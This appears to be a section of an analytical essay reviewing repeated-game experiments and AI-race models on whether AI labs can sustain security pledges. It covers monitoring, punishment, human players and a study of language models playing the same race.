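Repetition might still sustain cooperation if promises fail in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, whether a pair played again was random, so nobody knew which round would be the last. People cooperated more often when cooperation could be an equilibrium in theory, but many still defected. Cooperation became common only when it was worth trying even for a player who seriously doubted that the partner would cooperate.

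The survey measures those doubts with the belief threshold between the grim strategy and always defecting. In the earlier example of labs that detect cheating after a delay, the threshold rose from 6% to 79% as the lag grew from one quarter to six, though compliance remained an equilibrium. Judging by the experiments, compliance would probably be common with a one-quarter lag and rare with a six-quarter lag. The threshold passes 50% between four and five quarters, so a realistic limit on the lag is closer to one year than to the year and a half that theory permits.

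In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette kept the prisoner's dilemma fixed and varied what players saw. Under perfect monitoring, players saw their partner's actual choices. Under public monitoring, both players saw the same unreliable signal of each choice. Under private monitoring, each player saw an unreliable signal that the other did not see. Players sustained cooperation under all three. When signals were unreliable, they were more lenient, tending to overlook a first bad sign.

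This is encouraging for pledges that rely on imperfect audits. Private monitoring is perhaps the closest to the labs' situation, where each company forms its own impression of its rivals. But the players received a signal every round, whereas a lab may get no reliable information about a rival's security for years. Leniency would then give a lab that breaks its pledge even more time before the others respond.

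### A race between safe and unsafe teams

Ordinary repeated games have no finishing line. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race for a large prize in which two teams choose between safe and unsafe development. The main version has these parts:

- A safe team advances one step per round and pays a cost c = 1.
- An unsafe team pays nothing extra and advances s = 1.5 steps.
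- The teams share a benefit b = 4 in each round, in proportion to speed.
- The first to complete W steps wins B = 10,000, and teams that tie split it.
- A team that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p. A team that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.
- With some probability in each round, others discover unsafe play, and the team loses that round's benefit.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 teams. Each team can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's previous move. Teams tend to imitate successful ones and occasionally pick a strategy at random.

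When the race is short, with W = 100, the prize outweighs everything else and the algebra is simple. Measured as a share of the prize per round, two safe teams get R = 1/2 each. An unsafe team gets T = (1 − p)s against a safe rival and P = (1 − p)s/2 against an unsafe one, and a safe team that faces an unsafe one gets S = 0. With s = 1.5, the risk decides which game the teams are playing:

| Risk of a setback (p) | Game | What the population learns |
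|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both teams prefer that neither is safe | Unsafe play |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe play |
| 67% to 78% | Assurance game, threshold above 50% | Unsafe play |
| Above 78% | Assurance game, threshold below 50% | Safe play |

Han and colleagues call the whole range from 33% to 78% a "dilemma zone", because teams would be better off if they all played safe but they learn to play unsafe. The zone includes both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. In its upper part, no team would play unsafe against a rival it was sure would play safe, yet the population still drifts to unsafe play because teams trust each other too little.

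Copying the rival doesn't change these boundaries, because a team that starts safe and then retaliates is already behind, and in a short race it stays behind. Detection doesn't change them either, because a team caught cheating loses only a round's income, not the prize. Even making it forfeit its income in every later round has no effect. In a race of a million steps, however, income along the way matters more than the prize, and the chance of detection becomes one of the main influences on behaviour. Security audits may therefore do little to deter a lab that expects to win soon, unless being caught would also mean losing some of the winnings, such as government contracts.

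In the short race, adding teams expands the dilemma zone until the zone in which safe play prevails disappears. This happens because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins.

### Commitments with punishment

Han and several of the same colleagues then added voluntary pledges to the short race. In the model of Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, whose journal version appeared in 2022, two teams can agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. A team that breaks it loses speed, and so does a team that punishes the breach itself. There are five strategies:

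| Strategy | Commits? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe under an agreement, unsafe without one, and punishes violators |
| Quiet complier | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
| False promiser | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open refuser | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent | No | Always safe |

Commitments help most in the lower part of the dilemma zone, where punishers take over. Punishers defeat false promisers by slowing them down, and open refusers by playing unsafe against anyone who won't commit, so that refusing brings no advantage. This strategy resembles a conditional pledge with a penalty attached. At a risk of 60%, allowing commitments reduces unsafe play for most combinations of penalty and cost.

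The result depends heavily on how much speed a team loses by punishing a violator. In the favourable case, the violator loses 1.0 and the honest team that punishes it loses 0.3. The violator then moves at 0.5 and the honest team at 0.7, so the honest team still wins. If the honest team also loses 1.0, it stops, and some false promisers survive. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, so that the honest team loses no speed. A penalty of 1.0 works better than one of 0.5, which would only slow the violator to the speed of a safe team.

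Commitments don't reduce unsafe play when the risk is low, because teams that openly refuse to commit do best. Han and colleagues count this as a success because punishing every unsafe team would hold back useful innovation, whereas a voluntary agreement leaves teams free to decline. That judgment assumes that the racing teams themselves bear the harm from a setback. If a stolen model mostly harms the public, a lab's open refusal to protect it is hardly a success. When the risk is very high, commitments add little, since most teams act safely without them.

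The model also leaves out the hardest part of a security pledge, which is detecting and punishing violations. It assumes that partners always notice a violation, never accuse an honest team, and always have a penalty that works. Real labs may not find out that a rival is neglecting security, and they have no agreed way to slow it down if they do.

### People in the race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a version of this race with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited online workers, 340 of whom finished. Each played one of two competing companies for a fixed £2 and a bonus of up to £5. Safe development advanced a company 1.0 step per round, while unsafe development advanced it 1.5 steps and paid more in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one,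 which gives nine rounds on average.

The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or 50 if the two tied. A company that won or tied then risked losing everything. Its risk was the share of rounds it had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round.

If players had to be always safe or always unsafe, these maximums would greatly change the game. At 10%, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is an assurance game, with belief thresholds of about 68% and 3% respectively. But people could change course, and a single unsafe round put a player half a step ahead of a rival who stayed safe throughout. Domingos and Han accounted for changes of course with an evolutionary model that includes players who copy their rivals. At its main settings,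 the model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost entirely safe play at 90%.

From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% condition later. A separate test of risk appetite didn't predict unsafe play either. The evolutionary model fits the data only when its players imitate success so weakly that they behave almost at random.

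A rival's previous move mattered more. Players who had just seen an unsafe move had roughly twice the odds of making one in the next round. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were ahead after two safe moves were less likely to switch to an unsafe one, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The researchers chose the analyses behind both findings after seeing the main results, and neither finding establishes cause.

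The response to rivals is the finding worth taking seriously for labs. It fits an assurance game, in which players match each other, but it also fits tit for tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If labs respond the same way, letting them see each other's behavior can spread carelessness as well as care.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put AI language models through the same race. Each model played ten races against a copy of itself at each level of risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices, with the human figures again starting from the second round.

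| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The three Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, while the two GPT models showed little consistent response. Over the first five rounds, across all risk levels, Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people. Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest, a much sharper change than people showed.

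GPT-5.4 nano had nearly the same averages as people but played differently. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice but was little help in predicting the model's. People also varied more. Their first five rounds covered all eleven typical patterns of play, whereas 95% of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three. An average can therefore hide one player who would make a pledge fail for everyone else.

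Small changes in the instructions had large effects on how the models played. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game at all. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. That test doesn't show whether the models in the table understood the game. These simulated races cost little to run, but for now they are better evidence about particular models and prompts than about what companies would do.

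### From small stakes to a few large firms

Students playing for $10 and online workers playing for a few pounds risk little by experimenting. A lab has billions of dollars at stake, and lawyers and security staff help it decide. It may calculate more carefully than a student, which would help a pledge in an assurance game and hurt one in a prisoner's dilemma. The difference in stakes alone therefore doesn't show whether the experimental results overestimate or underestimate how well pledges would work.

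A clearer problem is that the players in these experiments had the same payoffs as their partners and knew it, so they only had to guess what the partner would do. A lab must also guess whether its rival's payoffs match its own. Promises between companies probably achieve less than the experiments on messages suggest, because a lab tempted to break its promise can pass for a sincere one.

The evidence on repetition applies better to labs. Leading labs are few and meet the same rivals year after year, much like the fixed pairs that reached the best outcome. But six labs are enough for the collapse seen in larger groups. Players in an experiment can also try a new choice in the next round, while a lab may need years to show the result of changing its security.

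The experiments and simulations differ most from real AI labs in observability. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette varied it directly, and the race model of Han and colleagues varies the chance of detection, but in both, information arrives promptly. In the race experiment with human players, participants saw everything. An experiment closer to weight security would give six players unequal and private payoffs, hide their spending on protection, and include a thief who strikes rarely and sometimes goes unnoticed. Researchers could then add late and fallible audits for some groups and penalties for others, and see which led more players to keep their pledges.
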